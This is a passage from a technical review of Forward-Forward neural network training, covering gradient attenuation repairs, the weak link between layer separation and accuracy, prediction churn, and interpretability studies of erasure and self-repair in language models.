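where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, κ sets the level of H at which the weight is halved, and τ sets how sharply it changes. With κ = 0 and τ = 1, an input with H = 3 gets a weight of 0.03 and one with H = −3 gets 0.67. On CIFAR-10, this raised the fourth block's separation from 0.74 to 3.11 in single runs. Raising κ to 4 restored most of the history and brought separation back down to 0.96.

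With the gate at κ = 0, the fourth block's share of the goodness in its own training score rose from 14% to 98%. This increase overstates the improvement, because the gate removes most of the inherited goodness from the total. The block's own goodness for the right label is more informative, and it rose from 0.38 to 2.36.

The third repair is an auxiliary loss that depends only on each block's own margin. Its weight increases with depth, from 0.25 in the first of four blocks to 1.00 in the last. From the second block on, it also weights examples in proportion to sigmoid(−βP), scaled to average 1 within each batch, so that examples the earlier blocks have not separated get the most weight. For any example with m at or below zero, the loss guarantees a slope of at least λwβ/2, where λ is the block's weight and w is the example's weight.

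This guarantee weakens when w is close to zero, which can happen. An example with an earlier margin of 1.76 gets about 1/570 of the weight of one with no earlier margin. The weight falls with P even faster than R does, because it uses the earlier margins without the 0.7. The auxiliary loss only partly restored separation. In a larger CIFAR-10 network, the fourth block still ended at 0.61, compared with 3.28 in a network with neither the history term nor the auxiliary loss.

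The fourth repair, which Yousefiramandi calls missing-gradient compensation, follows from the formula. If the cumulative loss delivers a fraction R of the local gradient, adding the local loss with a weight of 1 − R, treated as a constant, restores the full local gradient. At the second block's average margins, the added weight would be 0.993. The implementation never lets the weight fall below zero, so examples with a negative P can get more than the full gradient. The repair raised the last block's separation from 0.96 to 5.61 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.75 to 5.25 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs each.

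No repair raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. The collapse also occurred, and could be repaired, with the squared hinge loss, which has a different shape.

### What the auxiliary-loss control found

The compensated method restored both the missing gradient and the separation, but this is weaker support for the theory than it seemed, because the method made three changes at once. It removed the auxiliary loss from the first block without replacing it, removed the auxiliary loss from the later blocks, and added the compensating term to those later blocks.

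To separate the effects of these changes, Yousefiramandi trained more CIFAR-10 networks, with three runs of each version. One version kept the cumulative loss but dropped the auxiliary loss everywhere and used no compensation. Another used compensation but kept the first block's auxiliary loss.

| Training loss | Separation, block 2 | Separation, block 3 | Separation, block 4 | Free-riding index, block 4 |
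|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, with auxiliary | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Cumulative, without auxiliary | 4.17 | 5.75 | 4.88 | 0.97 |
| Compensated | 4.41 | 6.03 | 5.25 | – |
| Compensated, auxiliary in first block | – | – | 5.28 | – |

Removing the auxiliary loss, without adding compensation, raised the fourth block's separation by 4.13. This was 92% of the 4.50 gain that had appeared to come from compensation. The compensating term added the remaining 0.37, or 8%. Before the runs, Yousefiramandi had predicted in writing that separation without the auxiliary loss would stay below 4.72, but it did not. The current version of the paper corrects Yousefiramandi's claim during peer review that compensation restored the deep blocks.

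The free-riding index did not distinguish the collapsed network (0.96) from the healthy one (0.97), which had slightly more attenuation. This is expected from the formula, because the index depends mainly on the margins of the earlier blocks, and those were larger in the healthy network. Repairing the second and third blocks therefore makes the fourth block look more like a free rider by this measure.

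A diagnostic can therefore be accurate without identifying the cause of a collapse. The index accurately measures the small fraction of the local gradient that the cumulative term gives the fourth block. It cannot show whether the block would have grown stronger with the rest of that gradient, because it leaves out the other losses and the course of training. It also covers only one run per version, at the end of training, when attenuation is strongest. In a compensated CIFAR-100 run, the compensating weight in the second block averaged 0.64 over all of training but 0.84 in the last epoch. Attenuation earlier in training might have mattered more.

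In the control, all three runs with the auxiliary loss used one type of GPU, and all three without it used another, with different software versions, so the 4.13 difference includes any effect of the hardware. The two compensated versions ran on a mixture of machines, and their separations differed by only 0.01 to 0.05 between paired runs, whether or not the pair shared a GPU type. Hardware is therefore unlikely to explain a difference a hundred times larger, but a rerun on matched machines would settle the question.

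Nor does the result show that the auxiliary loss is the cause everywhere. Separation in the last block varied as follows across Yousefiramandi's networks:

| Network | No history | γ = 0.7 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10, with auxiliary | – | 0.75 | – |
| Small CIFAR-10, without auxiliary | – | 4.88 | 0.94 |
| Large CIFAR-10, with auxiliary | 7.72 | 0.61 | – |
| Large CIFAR-10, without auxiliary | 3.28 | – | 0.70 |
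| CIFAR-100, with auxiliary | 4.78 | 0.96 | – |

With γ = 1, the last block's measured contribution collapsed in both CIFAR-10 networks, even though neither had the auxiliary loss. Unlike the healthy γ = 0.7 network, the small one gave the history its full weight, used a different optimizer setting, and lacked a small penalty meant to make scores improve from block to block. Any of these differences might explain its collapse.

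The CIFAR-100 row is the best evidence that the history itself matters, because those networks all had the auxiliary loss and differed only in the history term. Removing the history raised separation fivefold. In the small CIFAR-10 network, removing the auxiliary loss was enough to raise separation, even with the history kept. The two losses most likely interact. Without the history, the auxiliary loss did no visible harm. The large CIFAR-10 network had more separation there with the auxiliary loss than without it, although that comparison uses single runs and also changed the block-to-block penalty.

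Yousefiramandi leaves open how the interaction works. One possibility is that both losses concentrate on the few examples the earlier blocks got wrong, so nothing pushes the last block to separate the rest. In the networks without history, a full-strength local loss would do so. But this doesn't explain why the cumulative loss alone, which concentrates on the same examples, produced a separation of 4.88.

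### Declines with no history term

Attenuation cannot explain every weak deep block. When Yousefiramandi trained networks without the history term on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset with 200 classes, separation still peaked in the second block and then declined, for unknown reasons.

Wu and colleagues propose two mechanisms that need no history term. The first is that all layers train at once, so each update to one layer changes the inputs that the next layer learns from. They prove that the average loss falls quickly to within a certain distance of its minimum, but the proof gives only an upper limit on the remaining error. In small test networks with 2 to 16 layers, the loss did level off at a point that depended on depth.

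In the second mechanism, the internal vectors for different inputs grow more alike with depth, until they are hard to distinguish. Backpropagation can counteract this because inputs that require different outputs produce different error signals, which are passed back to earlier layers. A local goodness loss provides no such signal from later layers. The proof of this effect assumes layers with independent random weights and a condition that makes the vectors converge, so it may not describe trained networks well.

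To test the drawbacks of local training, Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer image network into groups and let gradients flow within each group but not between groups. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53% when every layer was its own group and 79% when all twelve formed one group, compared with 86% for ordinary backpropagation. They also measured the diversity of the training signals by their effective number of independent directions, which was 2.2 with single-layer groups, 8.0 with one group, and 31.7 with backpropagation.

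These results show that blocking gradients between layers substantially reduces accuracy. They are weaker evidence that low diversity is the reason, because accuracy and diversity did not always change together. Going from six groups to three raised accuracy from 58% to 72%, while diversity stayed at 5.1.

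## Large changes in layer diagnostics with small changes in accuracy

Yousefiramandi trained the same Forward-Forward network under four rules to test whether repairing a weak last block makes the network more accurate. The last block's separation varied almost sixfold, but accuracy varied by at most about one percentage point. The network with the highest separation was the least accurate under its own scoring rule.

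### The central experiment

The main comparison uses CIFAR-100 and a four-block network with 9.5 million parameters. Three of the rules differ only in their history term. The cumulative rule gives this term a weight of 0.7, the gated rule reduces that weight on easy examples, and the no-history rule drops the term. All three keep the auxiliary loss, and the fourth rule replaces it with missing-gradient compensation.

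Yousefiramandi trained three networks under each rule, each with a different random seed. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, and here also which 5,000 images are held back for validation.

Each network then classified the same 10,000 test images in four ways. The first used the network's own rule, the plain sum of its block scores. The second used a readout trained by backpropagation on the frozen network. The readout has 25 million parameters, many more than the network itself. The other two repeated these methods but averaged the scores for each image and its mirror image. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

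| Training rule | Separation, block 4 | Summed score | Summed score, mirrored | Trained readout | Trained readout, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 4.78 | 66.37 | 66.93 | 68.54 | 69.23 |
| Gated | 1.71 | 66.35 | 67.35 | 68.44 | 69.07 |
| Cumulative | 0.96 | 66.78 | 67.41 | 68.51 | 68.96 |
| Compensated | 5.61 | 65.73 | 66.58 | 68.24 | 69.09 |

The next table compares each of the other rules with the cumulative one, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

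| Training rule | Summed score | Summed score, mirrored | Trained readout | Trained readout, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | −0.42 (−0.76 to −0.07) | −0.48 (−0.82 to −0.15) | +0.04 (−0.26 to +0.34) | +0.28 (−0.02 to +0.56) |
| Gated | −0.43 (−0.79 to −0.08) | −0.07 (−0.40 to +0.27) | −0.07 (−0.39 to +0.24) | +0.11 (−0.20 to +0.42) |
| Compensated | −1.05 (−1.46 to −0.62) | −0.83 (−1.23 to −0.42) | −0.27 (−0.68 to +0.14) | +0.13 (−0.27 to +0.53) |

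All the intervals for the no-history and gated rules lie within one point of zero. Under the summed score, the cumulative network, which has by far the weakest last block, did slightly better than the others. The compensated network lost 1.05 points, and the trained readout recovered most or all of that loss.

A point of accuracy is small next to a sixfold change in separation, but it isn't negligible, since the no-history network leads the best earlier Forward-Forward result that Yousefiramandi lists for CIFAR-100 by only 0.95 points.

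Yousefiramandi proposed the compensated rule as a test that could refute the claim that weak deep blocks do not limit accuracy. If restoring the missing gradient changed accuracy materially, that would count against the claim. Yousefiramandi acknowledges that the loss of 1.05 points meets this criterion, read literally, but argues that only a gain would have shown that weak blocks were the limiting factor. That seems right for the narrow claim, but the loss does count against the broader idea that one can reshape the blocks without reducing accuracy.

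It is unclear whether compensation caused the drop in accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 control, dropping the auxiliary loss lowered accuracy under the summed score by 0.43 points (0.12 to 0.74), although those networks also ran on different hardware. No one has separated the two changes on CIFAR-100.

### How certain the differences are

Yousefiramandi calculated these intervals by pooling the predictions of all three seeds and repeatedly resampling the test images. The intervals therefore include uncertainty from the choice of test images, but not how much the result would vary if the networks were trained again.

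The results for individual seeds give a rough idea of that variation. Under the summed score, the compensated network lost 0.65, 1.19 and 1.31 points. A standard t-interval for these three differences runs from −1.92 to −0.18, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. With the trained readout and no mirroring, the differences were +0.62, −0.66 and −0.77, which give an interval from −2.19 to +1.65, so the recovery is much less certain.

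The same calculation supports the result for the three history rules fairly well. Seven of the eight intervals comparing the no-history and gated rules with the cumulative rule stay within one point of zero. The exception, for the no-history rule under the mirrored summed score, runs from −1.10 to +0.13. Three seeds give wide intervals, so this is a reason to train more networks rather than evidence of a larger effect.

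Another limitation is that the separation figures come from training images at the last epoch, while the accuracy figures come from test images at the checkpoint that did best on validation. The difference in checkpoint hardly matters on CIFAR-100, where separation was almost the same at both points, but it can matter a lot on CIFAR-10. In one no-history network, the last block's separation was 3.69 at the selected checkpoint and 7.72 at the end of training.

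### Why redistribution does not explain the result

Redistribution cannot explain the flat accuracy, because retraining changed the class totals and many of the predictions. Networks trained under different history rules disagreed on 13.0–13.7% of test images with the mirrored trained readout and on 17.3–18.0% with the summed score. The compensated and cumulative networks disagreed on about 22.7% and 25.3–26.2%.

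Accuracy stayed level because gains and losses nearly cancelled. The table compares the no-history and cumulative networks under the mirrored trained readout.

| Seed | Only no-history right | Only cumulative right | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 294 | 257 | +0.37 points |
| Second | 468 | 440 | +0.28 points |
| Third | 299 | 281 | +0.18 points |

For the first seed, 551 images changed between right and wrong, and the no-history network got 37 more images right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a difference of about 23 would be typical, so 37 is not surprising. On average, 6.8% of images changed between right and wrong. In the remaining disagreements, about half of the total, both answers were wrong.

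The changes were less balanced for the compensated network, and they favored the cumulative network for every seed. Under the summed score, only the cumulative network was right on 704, 748 and 763 images for the three seeds, and only the compensated network was right on 639, 629 and 632. The 1.05-point loss in accuracy greatly understates how many answers changed.

### Whether 13% is a lot of disagreement

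Two networks trained with the same rule can still make different predictions on many inputs. Researchers call this prediction churn. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Cormier and colleagues and distinguishes churn from different training data from churn due to random choices during training.

Yousefiramandi measured this baseline only on CIFAR-10. Networks trained under the same rule with different seeds disagreed on 8.6–8.8% of test images, compared with 6.7–7.0% for networks trained under different rules with the same seed. Changing the seed therefore altered more predictions than changing the rule, even though the rules produced separations from 0.75 to 5.28. Part of the seed effect may come from the data, because the seed also determines which images are held out.

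For CIFAR-100, the closest comparison comes from ordinary networks. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports results for two standard image classifiers, each trained several times with new seeds. Predictions differed between runs on 18.8% of test images for ResNet-18 and 26.8% for the deeper ResNet-56. Using a running average of the weights from training, instead of the final weights, reduced these rates to 11.7% and 17.1%. Yousefiramandi's networks also use averaged weights, so 13% is about what one would expect from retraining alone.

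This weakens one of the study's conclusions. Yousefiramandi takes the disagreement of 22.7–26.2% as evidence that compensation changes what the network learns. This disagreement is larger than that between history rules on the same images and seeds, so the compensated rule probably had a larger effect than switching between those rules. But without comparing two compensated networks that differ only in their seed, we cannot tell how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, the compensated network did not show unusual disagreement with the others.

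Yousefiramandi also describes the predictions that changed as lying near the decision boundary, but gives no margins for them, and the near balance of gains and losses does not show that they were close to it. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found churn between retrained networks even on correctly classified images, though at a lower rate than on misclassified ones. Comparing the cumulative network's margins on images whose predictions changed with its margins on the rest would show whether the changes were concentrated near the boundary, and would need only the saved class scores.

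### How little the late blocks add

A simpler explanation for the flat accuracy is that these networks hardly need their last two blocks. Yousefiramandi let each image stop at its own depth, but also used the validation images to choose one fixed stopping point for each of the nine networks trained under the history rules, then measured test accuracy at that point.

Stopping after two blocks was best for all nine networks. It halved the computation and raised test accuracy by an average of 0.79 points. The gain was 1.01 points without history, 0.96 with the gate and 0.39 under the cumulative rule. After two blocks, the three rules were again within about 0.2 points of each other on average.

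The no-history networks are the clearest case. Their fourth block had a separation of 4.78, five times that of the cumulative networks. Yet accuracy was 0.02 points higher when stopping after the first block than when using all four. The later blocks clearly favored the right label over a hard wrong one, but presumably they mostly reinforced the first block's prediction.

If a network needs only its first block or two, repairing the fourth is unlikely to help much. The experiment gives little information about networks whose accuracy depends on the last block.

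Separation also depends on the size of the right label's lead over a wrong one, which accuracy does not measure. In three of the larger CIFAR-10 networks, the fourth block's separation ranged from 0.61 to 3.28, but in all three, the score used in that block's training loss was higher for the right label than for a wrong one on 99.5% of examples. Across twelve variants of the network, this percentage also tracked accuracy better than separation did, with a correlation of 0.67, although one variant had failed to train properly and may account for much of the correlation.

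Some evidence suggests that the repaired blocks hold useful information that the plain sum does not use. Fitted block weights raised accuracy by 0.60 points in the cumulative networks, 1.39 in the no-history networks and 1.38 in the gated networks. With these weights, the no-history networks went from trailing the cumulative ones by 0.42 points to leading them by 0.37. Their extra gain of 0.79 points (interval 0.48 to 1.11) is small but consistent with a real benefit from the repaired blocks. Yousefiramandi treats this analysis as exploratory.

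### Readouts that tell the networks apart

The networks look much less alike when the readout uses only part of the available information or does not weight it well. Yousefiramandi fitted several simple classifiers to the frozen networks. Some used all 400 block scores (one per class, for 100 classes, from each of four blocks), some used only the fourth block's 100 scores, and others used a pooled embedding, which is the average of the internal vectors. One of these classifiers, nearest neighbors, labels an image according to the ten most similar validation images.

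| Readout | No history | Gated | Cumulative | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All block scores, normalized, logistic regression | 66.48 | 66.28 | 65.91 | 0.58 |
| All block scores, normalized, nearest neighbors | 59.34 | 60.81 | 60.18 | 1.47 |
| All block scores, raw, nearest neighbors | 39.68 | 46.80 | 48.25 | 8.58 |
| Block 4 scores, logistic regression | 47.40 | 54.74 | 55.80 | 8.40 |
| Block 4 scores, nearest neighbors | 34.21 | 38.30 | 40.91 | 6.70 |
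| Pooled embedding, all blocks, nearest neighbors | 37.52 | 36.49 | 32.82 | 4.70 |
| Pooled embedding, block 4, logistic regression | 38.04 | 36.58 | 33.67 | 4.37 |

In the fourth block, the cumulative networks had the lowest separation, but a classifier using their scores was 8.40 points more accurate than one using scores from the no-history networks, which had much higher separation. A possible reason is that separation is the right label's average lead over one wrong label, so large leads on easy images can raise it. Choosing among 100 classes requires a useful pattern across all the scores.

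The internal vectors of the same block gave the opposite ranking, with the no-history networks 4.37 points ahead of the cumulative ones. Which training rule looks better for the fourth block therefore depends on whether one compares its scores or its vectors, and the summed score shows neither difference.

Some of the differences come from scale, because nearest neighbors compares distances and a block with larger numbers can dominate the comparison. Normalizing each block's scores cut the range from 8.58 points to 1.47.

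The compensated network also stood out when Yousefiramandi trained one extra Forward-Forward block on top of each frozen network, using the first seed. By itself, this block reached 64.07% on the compensated network, compared with 62.76% on the cumulative one and 61.86% on the no-history one. Adding the original blocks' scores brought all four networks within 0.55 points of each other. The compensated network's last vectors seem to give a new block more class information, but most of that information is already in the earlier scores.

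Yousefiramandi accordingly limits the claim of stable accuracy to the summed score and a few structured readouts. Other measures of a layer may track accuracy better than separation does. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), a study of how these networks behave during training, measured how accurately each layer could classify images by itself. Layer accuracy correlated strongly with whole-network accuracy at every depth, although the linear correlation weakened considerably in deeper and wider layers. The study covered different network sizes and used a different diagnostic, so it doesn't contradict Yousefiramandi's result, but it suggests that some layer diagnostics are related to accuracy.

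### Other losses, depths and datasets

The same pattern appears with a different training loss. Yousefiramandi trained three CIFAR-10 networks with history and three without, using a squared hinge loss, which becomes exactly flat once the margin is large enough. The fourth block's separation was 1.67 with history and 4.44 without, while the first block's barely changed. Accuracy differed by at most 0.16 points under any of the four scoring methods.

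The CIFAR-10 control of the auxiliary loss also fits this pattern, since every interval for a difference in accuracy stayed within one point of zero. Under the summed score, the three rules that dropped the auxiliary loss from the later blocks were still 0.29–0.43 points less accurate than the cumulative rule.

Networks with eight blocks produced the largest changes in separation. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with the mirrored trained readout. The gated row is an average over three seeds, and the others are single runs.

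| Training rule | Separation, block 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full-weight history, no auxiliary loss | 0.15 | 86.79% |
| Cumulative, weight 0.7 | 0.82 | 86.97% |
| No history | 3.02 | 87.21% |
| Gated | 6.65 | 87.12% |

For the one seed that all four rules shared, the gated network's separation was 6.94, about 45 times the full-weight network's, but its accuracy was only 0.05 points higher. As in the shallower networks, late blocks were largely unnecessary. In six gated networks, stopping the sum after one block instead of continuing through all eight changed validation accuracy by at most 0.26 points.

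In a larger set of eight-block networks, with 32 alternative feed-forward parts in each block, the cumulative network had the lowest separation, 0.42, but the highest accuracy, 89.61%, compared with 89.22% for the no-history network. Yousefiramandi notes that the auxiliary loss might therefore begin to help in deeper networks. Each rule was run with only one seed, so the 0.39-point difference is not enough to settle this.

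Comparisons across seeds also found no clear link between separation and accuracy, but the choice of checkpoint affected the result. An earlier analysis compared separation at the end of training with accuracy at the selected checkpoint and found a rank correlation of 0.53 (p = 0.007) under one scoring method. When both were measured at the same epoch, the correlation fell to 0.38 (p = 0.06), and no scoring method gave a significant result. There were 19 networks in six configurations, too few to rule out a modest relation.

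Tiny ImageNet offers weaker support than Yousefiramandi suggests for the claim that separation doesn't track accuracy. Yousefiramandi cites it as another such case because separation declined after the second block while accuracy rose with every block, from 35.71% after one to 46.10%, 48.41% and 48.75%. But the gains shrank from 10.4 points to 2.3 and then 0.3, so the second block, which had the highest separation, also added more accuracy than either later block. These accuracies come from one seed, and Yousefiramandi trained only no-history networks on this dataset, so there is no comparison between training rules. It is also the only dataset in the study where the second and third blocks clearly matter, which makes it the obvious dataset for repeating the main experiment.

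The stable accuracy does not mean that these networks had reached a limit. A simplified version of the CIFAR-10 network reached 89.03% with Forward-Forward training and 93.85% with backpropagation, although the two used somewhat different augmentation (random changes to the training images). Stronger augmentation alone raised the backpropagation result from 87.43% to 93.85%. Architecture mattered even more, since Forward-Forward training reached only 29.85% on a plain convolutional network.

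This dependence on architecture is also a limitation, because Yousefiramandi designed the networks and the training method together and has not repeated the main comparison on classic Forward-Forward networks or on full-size ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 networks leave out two of the more specialized components, and removing individual components on CIFAR-10 changed accuracy by less than half a point. This makes it less likely that one unusual component produced the result, but all the direct evidence comes from one author, small images and closely related networks.

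### Similar results in networks trained by backpropagation

Researchers have also changed the layer diagnostics of networks trained by backpropagation without much effect on accuracy. Most of these experiments use centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the patterns of similarity among the same inputs in two layers. A CKA of 1 means the patterns match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) inserted a linear layer into a trained network. The layer initially copied its input exactly and was then trained to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy. Fitting such a layer to connect two separately trained networks gave an average CKA of 0.92 for one architecture and 0.88 for another. By this measure, the altered layer was less similar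 to the original than a different network was.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes stronger manipulations. Moving the internal vector of a single example can reduce the CKA between two otherwise identical sets of vectors almost to zero without making the classes harder to separate. Researchers have also set the CKA between several layers to values chosen in advance, with little effect on the network's behavior. Conversely, when researchers removed some of the main directions of variation from a layer's vectors, CKA remained high even after accuracy had dropped by more than 15%.

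*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives a more visual example. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They then adjusted its hidden activations on 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, while requiring every predicted label in the training set to stay the same.

These experiments show that such changes are possible, but the researchers produced them deliberately. Yousefiramandi's networks are more informative about ordinary training because no loss term targeted a change in separation at constant accuracy. The CKA and elephant-picture results concern internal vectors rather than contributions to a score, so they parallel the Forward-Forward result but do not replicate it.

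*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested a change to normalization in language models that was designed to make late layers contribute more. At both model sizes, the diagnostics moved in the opposite direction. A score for how deep in the model computation occurs shifted toward earlier layers, and the accuracy of answers read from intermediate layers leveled off at an earlier layer than in the unmodified model.

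Layer diagnostics and accuracy do sometimes agree. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) compared image classifiers of different depths and found that doubling the depth improved accuracy, but larger increases reduced it. In the network with eight times the original depth, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Classifiers fitted to each layer confirmed that these layers added nothing, since accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. But these layers need not have caused the network's lower accuracy, because very deep networks can also be harder to train for other reasons.

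## What direct contributions miss about later layers

A layer's direct contribution can mislead even when nobody retrains or adjusts the network, because it leaves out how later layers use that layer's output. They may remove the output, amplify it, or compensate if it is missing.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Researchers often study a layer by ablating it, which means removing its output or replacing it with another value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) uses standard definitions from causal inference to distinguish three effects of ablation. The total effect is the change in the network's output when all later layers respond to the ablation. The direct effect is the change when every other layer keeps its output from the original run. The indirect effect is the change when the layer's own output stays in the final sum but later layers respond as if it had been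 ablated.

Suppose a network has two layers. Layer 1 writes x, layer 2 reads x and writes f(x), and the score is x + f(x). If we count a fall in the score as positive, removing layer 1 has these effects:

direct effect = x

indirect effect = f(x) − f(0)

total effect = x + f(x) − f(0)

The total effect is the sum of the other two, provided that the scale of the final normalization doesn't change. The direct effect is then the same number that direct logit attribution gives the layer. The other effects depend on what layer 2 does:

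| Behavior of layer 2 | Score, intact | Score without layer 1 | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Amplification | 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |

With erasure, layer 2 cancels whatever layer 1 wrote. With self-repair, layer 2 writes nothing unless layer 1's output is missing, and then supplies the same 4 points itself, which it would have to compute from the original input. In both cases layer 1 has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of zero. With amplification, layer 1 has a direct effect close to zero, but the whole score depends on it.

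McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts each asked for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the word the model had originally ranked first. The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, which is surprising because losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that read from it. The two effects were poorly correlated except in late layers.

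### Erasure

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the heads and neurons that write to it have combined. Elhage and colleagues therefore speculated in 2021 that some components free up space by clearing information that the network has finished using.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. If b is a component's output and a is the residual stream at some later point, they measured how much of b remained with the projection ratio:

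PR(a, b) = (a · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is 1 when the full output remains and 0 when none does. For one attention head in the first layer, it stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in that third layer wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7% of the first head's output.

To check whether the six heads wrote in that direction for some unrelated reason, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the vectors that the six heads copy information from, and changed nothing else. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to what the first head had written.

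They next measured how erasure affects direct logit attribution. Because the six heads also do other work, the researchers ran them with and without the first head's output and took the difference to isolate the erasing part. In 30 samples of text, they calculated how much the first head and the erasing part each contributed directly to the gap in logits between the two most likely next words. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing part canceled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. A chart of this model's direct contributions by layer would show a positive contribution from the first layer and a negative one from the third, even though both largely reflect one signal being written and then removed.

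The researchers also wrote four prompts to exploit the problem. One describes something in a cupboard as being either on the top or on the bottom, but stops before "bottom", which the model correctly predicts. The first-layer head appears to favor "bottom" over "top". When the researchers gave the head unrelated text instead, its direct contribution hardly changed, while those of other highly credited heads changed a lot. The head produced much the same vector for either input, so its apparent preference for "bottom" could not have come from the prompt.

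This study covered one small model and one head, which the researchers chose because its result was striking. More recent work suggests that the outputs of early layers are often lost before the end of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that, in its main 12-layer model, a vector written before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one written in the last third of the model keeps up to eight tenths. Some of this loss may come from the layers rotating the residual stream as a whole rather than from erasure.

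### Compensation after a removal

To measure how later layers respond to an ablation, McGrath and colleagues calculated every layer's direct contribution twice. Let dₖ be the direct contribution of an attention or feed-forward part k in the intact run, and d′ₖ its contribution after the ablation. The compensatory effect is

CE = Σ (d′ₖ − dₖ)

where the sum covers every part after the ablated one. In the self-repair example, layer 2 goes from 0 to 4, so CE is 4. In the erasure example, it goes from −4 to 0, and CE is also 4. The formula therefore counts new support and the end of old opposition as the same thing.

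When researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18 in the Chinchilla model on one prompt, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the leading word's logit, lowered it less. Compensation followed the size of the lost contribution most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of its variation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

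Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes this behavior. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could train the remaining parts to compensate. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text by replacing the output of one head at a time. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across several model families, self-repair on average made up for part of the lost direct effect of many heads in later layers. But the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the correct word's logit rose when the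 head's output was replaced.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head and did so less after it was removed. The neurons involved varied with the text. In one test, no single neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the words examined. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

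Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data and read out a prediction at each later layer. In some cases, performance dropped sharply just after the skipped layer but recovered by the final layer. In TabPFN(2.5), though, performance usually did not recover when an early layer was skipped.

### Repair by the final normalization

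Some self-repair involves no later layer at all. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization enlarges every logit. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda show that, with no later layers to respond,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 20, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The remaining 19.5 is scaled up to 1.02 × 19.5 = 19.89, so the logit falls by only 0.11. The 2% change in scale offsets almost four fifths of the head's contribution.

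Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of words on which each head had the largest direct effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, the scale shrank on 91% of these words when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Averaged over heads in many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of the direct effect, which they present as a rough indication. Before averaging, they raised negative values to 0, which increases the average, and cut values above 100% to 100%, which lowers it.

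Two studies from late 2026 found a much smaller role for rescaling. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed increasing numbers of heads from GPT-2 XL and found that rescaling never restored more than 0.21 logits. With ten heads removed, rescaling supplied about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits the model recovered. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute to rescaling at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

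The choice of target probably explains much of the difference. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of one word, while both later studies measured the margin between competing answers, where most of the effect of a change in scale cancels out. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a matching prompt instead of deleting them, so the stream should shrink less. The 30% figure may therefore be about right for single logits but far too high for margins.

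### Backup or released opposition

Ahmad and colleagues also dispute the idea that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already counteracting the ablated component, and that the ablation only stops them from doing so.

They tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of values on a scale λ. At 1 a neuron has its normal activation, at −1 it has its activation for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. At each setting they measured how much other small units, such as single neurons in later layers, helped the right verdict. For most units the results fell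 close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

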